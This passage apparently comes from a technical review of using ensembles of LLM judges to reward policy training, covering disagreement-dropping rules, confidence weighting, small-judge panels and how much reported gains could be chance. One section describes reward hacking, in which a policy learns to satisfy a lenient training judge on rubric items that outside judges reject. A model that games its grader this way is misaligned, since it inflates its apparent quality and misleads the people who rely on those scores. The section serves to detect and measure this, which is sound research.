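Across 25,600 answers from four such runs, the rule dropped about a quarter, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from one judge being more lenient than the other. If one judge usually rates answers a point higher, a little extra disagreement in that direction is enough for the rule to drop an ordinary answer, while an answer that the stricter judge unexpectedly prefers may stay well under the threshold. Putting both judges on a common scale first would change which answers the rule drops,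 but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

They themselves warn that the rule could remove cases in which only one judge notices a safety problem.

### How much of the gain could be luck

The gain on GPQA, from 0.406 to 0.412, is only 0.6 of a question on a test of 99, and Liu and colleagues say it is not statistically significant over their five training runs. In their second test, they shuffled the answer choices and used all 198 questions, including the 99 on which they had chosen the threshold. On this test, the ensemble scored 0.393 and the best single judges 0.384, again with overlapping intervals.

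The HealthBench gain looks more secure. The 95% interval for the best ensemble runs from 0.353 to 0.374, entirely above the interval for each individual judge. But none of these intervals include variation between training runs, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for HealthBench.

Their search for the best threshold gives an idea of how large that variation is. This table shows the results for Gemini and DeepSeek on the sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

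| Threshold | Answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Dropping 2% of the answers as disputed lowered the score by 4.1 points, while dropping 5% raised it by 1.6. If dropping disputed answers helped, one would instead expect the score to rise smoothly to a peak and then fall.

Two of these runs were in effect repeats of each other. The two judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so their disagreement could only be a multiple of one ninth: 0.22 for a gap of two points, 0.33 for a gap of three. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 both lie between those values, so they drop exactly the same kinds of answers. The runs should have differed only by chance, yet their scores were 0.301 and 0.330. That difference of 2.9 points is larger than the 2.5 points by which the best ensemble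 beat the best single judge. (The sample used the tight length limit, which may exaggerate differences between runs.)

The search for the other pair, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, was just as uneven. The score was 0.331 without dropping, 0.337 at a threshold of 0.35, 0.365 at 0.30 and 0.235 at 0.25. Here Liu and colleagues chose the threshold on half of the HealthBench prompts and measured 0.362 on the other half. This rules out a lucky choice of prompts but not a lucky training run, because they tested the same trained policy on both halves.

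Other comparisons in the paper suggest the same thing. When Liu and colleagues replaced their confidence formula with the probability of the judge's most likely rating, the score on the 1,000 prompts fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266. But the two formulas often give nearly the same reward. In the example above, changing the confidences from 0.92 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.5 leaves the weighted average at 3.71. Such a small change in the reward seems unlikely to lower the score by 0.12 unless the runs are unstable or the second policy ran into the length limit.

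The evidence about dropping answers is also mixed. With plain whole-number ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the policy scored only 0.295 with dropping, well below its score with either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek only decided which answers to drop, the policy scored 0.342, compared with 0.339 without dropping. So for this pair, neither dropping nor confidence weighting helped much alone, and only the two together gave a clear gain. Each may depend on the other, but repeated runs of all four versions would be needed to tell.

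### Five small judges

Li and colleagues tested larger panels in *EVOLM*, where the model also writes the grading rubrics. Their usual judge was Qwen3-1.7B. In this test they added Qwen3-4B and three models with about one billion parameters each, from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families.

The combined reward they define is for the rubrics. Each judge uses a proposed rubric to score two answers, one of which should be better, and the rubric earns more if the judges favour the right one. The choice of rule therefore affects the policy at least partly through the rubrics it leads the model to write. Li and colleagues tried five rules:

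| Rule | Rubrics' accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| One judge (Qwen3-1.7B) | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| Mean of the scores | 37.9% | 67.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 66.2% |
| Share of votes, minus a penalty for disagreement | 45.7% | 67.7% |
| Average margin | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| Average margin, plus a bonus for agreement | 45.1% | 66.2% |

All five panels produced worse policies than the single judge did. The policy score is an average over twelve benchmarks, most of which have answer keys or run the policy's code, so grader bias can't explain much of the gap. The panel-trained policies did particularly badly on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, scoring 8 to 12 points below the policy trained on the single judge.

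Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that the added judges are calibrated differently, so averaging their scores scrambles the order of the answers. This fits the low accuracy of the rubrics trained on mean scores, but it fits the rest of the table less well. Constant offsets in a judge's scores cancel when that judge compares two answers. Differences in scale could distort the mean, but a majority vote ignores scale, and the policy trained with it was worse than the one trained on mean scores.

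A simpler explanation is that the added judges were poor. Li and colleagues don't report how the three smallest judges perform alone, but a Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters did no better than guessing on RewardBench 2. If the three were nearly as weak, they could outvote the other two. Suppose two judges each pick the better answer 80% of the time and the other three guess. If their errors are independent, a majority of the five is right 72.5% of the time, so the developer would do better using either good judge alone.

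Qwen3-4B isn't a weak judge by that measure, with an accuracy of 61.6%, but the policy trained with it as the only judge scored just 66.5% on average. The policy scores for the two panel members with known single-judge results average 67.9%, close to the 67.7% and 67.3% of the two best panels. Qwen3-1.7B, the single judge used for comparison, is also a demanding standard, because it produced the highest policy score of the six judge sizes that Li and colleagues tried. On this evidence, the panels did roughly as well as a typical member but not as well as an unusually good one.

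One advantage of the panels was that rubrics trained with several judges sometimes worked better for a judge outside the panel. With OLMo-3-7B as the new judge, the rule that penalises disagreement raised accuracy on JudgeBench, another test of judging, from 40.2% to 46.2%. The rule that adds a bonus for agreement to the average margin lowered it to 31.1%, so the advantage also depended on the rule.

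### Seeking out disagreement

In a small trial of DPO, Afrin and Shihab trained on the prompts that caused the most disagreement instead of dropping disputed answers, because they thought the model might learn the most from these prompts. The scorers listed in their paper are trained reward models, not prompted judges, but the question of whether to train on disputed examples applies to both.

In each of three rounds, the policy wrote several answers to every prompt. The scorers rated them on a common scale, and the program averaged the disagreement over each prompt's answers. One version of the policy trained on the prompts with the highest disagreement and the other on the same number of random prompts. Both versions used the mean score to decide which answer in a pair was preferred, so the trial doesn't compare the mean with another rule. Afrin and Shihab planned a comparison with the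 minimum but did not run it.

They repeated the trial with three random seeds and had a separate scorer rate the results on 120 new prompts. The policy trained on disputed prompts scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average of 0.023 with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

The trial was too small to settle which method is better, whatever the result. If the two methods are equally good, each seed is equally likely to favour either one, and all three favour the same one a quarter of the time. Three seeds therefore can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25 on this test. Reaching the usual 0.05 takes at least six seeds, all favouring the same method.

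### Why the grader must come from outside the ensemble

A judge used to train a policy is a poor choice for evaluating it. Suppose only one of two judges overrates a certain style, by a point. If the policy adopts that style, the mean reward rises by half a point even though true quality doesn't change. If the judge that overrates the style is then used to evaluate the policy, its score will show a full point of improvement.

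In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a training judge's scores can diverge from those of outside judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. A single judge, GPT-4o-mini in some runs and gpt-oss-120b in others, marked each rubric item as met or not. A panel of three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers, but its marks were not used in training.

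Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the rubric items that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met were rejected by all three outside judges. Requiring all three to reject an item makes this a cautious estimate of how much the policy was exploiting its judge. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science by the end of training.

GPT-4o-mini's own scores did not show this, since they kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 15% to 21% of newly rewarded medical items were unjustified, and this share did not trend upward. The HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

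This matters for the ensemble results because GPT-4o-mini was both a member of Liu and colleagues' best ensemble and their usual HealthBench grader. Their training was also much shorter, using 800 questions in total, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues went through 12,519 medical questions five times. A judge's weaknesses may not have had time to show. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge produced a better medical policy than training with gpt-oss-120b in the short runs and a worse one in the long runs, although the policies and questions also differed.

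When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the saved answers, the best ensemble's score fell by only 0.9 points, to 0.355, and it stayed 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek, the best single judge under the new grader. So Liu and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini as the grader, though it still comes from a single training run. The lead of the other ensemble, Gemini and DeepSeek with dropping, did depend on GPT-4o-mini. Its score fell from 0.347 to 0.322, which moved it from just above DeepSeek alone to below it. GPT-4o-mini had not helped to train this policy, so leaving the training judges out of the grading doesn't remove every bias, because the grader can still share a preference with them.

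A panel of outside graders reduces the influence of any one model's preferences but shares the limits of a panel of judges. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many rubric items as gpt-oss-120b, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement; in another third, it credited something the answer only implied; and in the rest, it accepted a claim that was only related to the required one. An ensemble of these two judges would therefore still reward vague and incomplete answers.

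Outside graders that use the rubric can also miss what it misses. Even with the stronger training judge, strong judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't. The trained policy covered more of the rubric's points but did worse on factual accuracy, conciseness and relevance. To check an ensemble, a developer should therefore ask some of the graders for an overall comparison without the rubric, or use a test with an answer key.

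The timing of the checks also matters. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure in which the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade the policy every 20 steps on questions unlike the training ones. The gap between their scores shows how much the training judge overrates the policy. The procedure also tracks the training reward, because a method that only slows learning would keep the gap small without improving the policy. The same test would suit the dropping rule, which removes part of the training signal.

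If a developer has already put every good judge into the ensemble, the policy itself can provide a partial check. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to produce those same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks. In each of their four main runs, the difference tracked the outside panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it stopped shrinking at about the same time as the panel's scores stopped improving. This check can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric it was given.

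### Ensembles compared with their members

The table gives each ensemble's result minus its members' results, in percentage points. For *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the figures are averages over the three datasets, and the best member is the one with the highest average. For the HealthBench figures, GPT-4o-mini was the grader.

| Study | Judges | Rule | Against the average member | Against the best member |
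|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Zephyr, Llama-3, Yi | Mean | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| Same | Same | Minimum | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Same | Same | Maximum | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Liu and colleagues, HealthBench | Gemini, DeepSeek | Mean | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Same | Same | Mean with dropping | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| Same | DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini | Mean with dropping | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Same | Same | Confidence weighting | −0.9 | −0.9 |
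| Same | Same | Confidence weighting with dropping | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, GPQA | Gemini, DeepSeek | Mean | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Same | DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| Same | Same | Confidence weighting with dropping | +4.0 | +1.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Five small models | Mean | Not known | −2.0 |
| Same | Same | Majority vote | Not known | −3.1 |
| Same | Same | Votes with a penalty for disagreement | Not known | −1.6 |
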